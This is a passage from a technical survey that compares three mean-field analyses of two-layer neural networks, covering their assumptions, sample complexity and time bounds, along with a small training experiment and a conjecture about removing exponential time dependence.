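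The method also worked in an experiment that the theorem does not cover. The experiment trained 2,000 neurons for 10,000 steps on the target x₁x₂, with 15 Gaussian inputs and a single output. Alignment with the target and the degrees of freedom rose during training, and the degrees of freedom rose further when the original labels were noisier. Deliberately adding noise to the labels during training lowered the degrees of freedom and the test loss.

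### Comparing the three results

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, except in d log d.

| | Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues | Shang and colleagues | *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sub-Gaussian, any covariance | Standard Gaussian, d fixed | Gaussian for alignment, {−1, 1}ᵈ for the kernel comparison |
| Target | Smooth link of a few directions | Network with the same σ | Any function in the union of kernel spaces |
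| Label noise | Sub-Gaussian | Bounded | None in the error bound |
| Penalty | Entropy and ridge | Entropy only, weights on a sphere | Entropy, and ridge on both layers |
| Examples | d_eff | Squared error of d/n or Md/n | d log d for one direction |
| λ | 1/d_eff | At most 1/n | 1/(d log d) |
| Guaranteed time | Exponential in d_eff | Exponential in n | Exponential in d log d |
| Width | Exponential in d_eff | Infinite | Exponential in d log d |

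The rates for Gaussian targets with a well-specified link are the sharpest, but the other two results let d grow with n and do not require knowing the link. The exponential time in all three comes from the Holley–Stroock lemma.

Shang and colleagues conjecture that a proof that used the known clusters of neurons could replace exp(−C/λ) with a power of λ. Nothing rules this out for fixed d. If the constants also grew only polynomially with d, noisy gradient descent would learn even links with a large generative exponent from about d examples in polynomial time. Statistical query methods cannot learn such links that efficiently, so the exponential dependence on d would probably remain for them.
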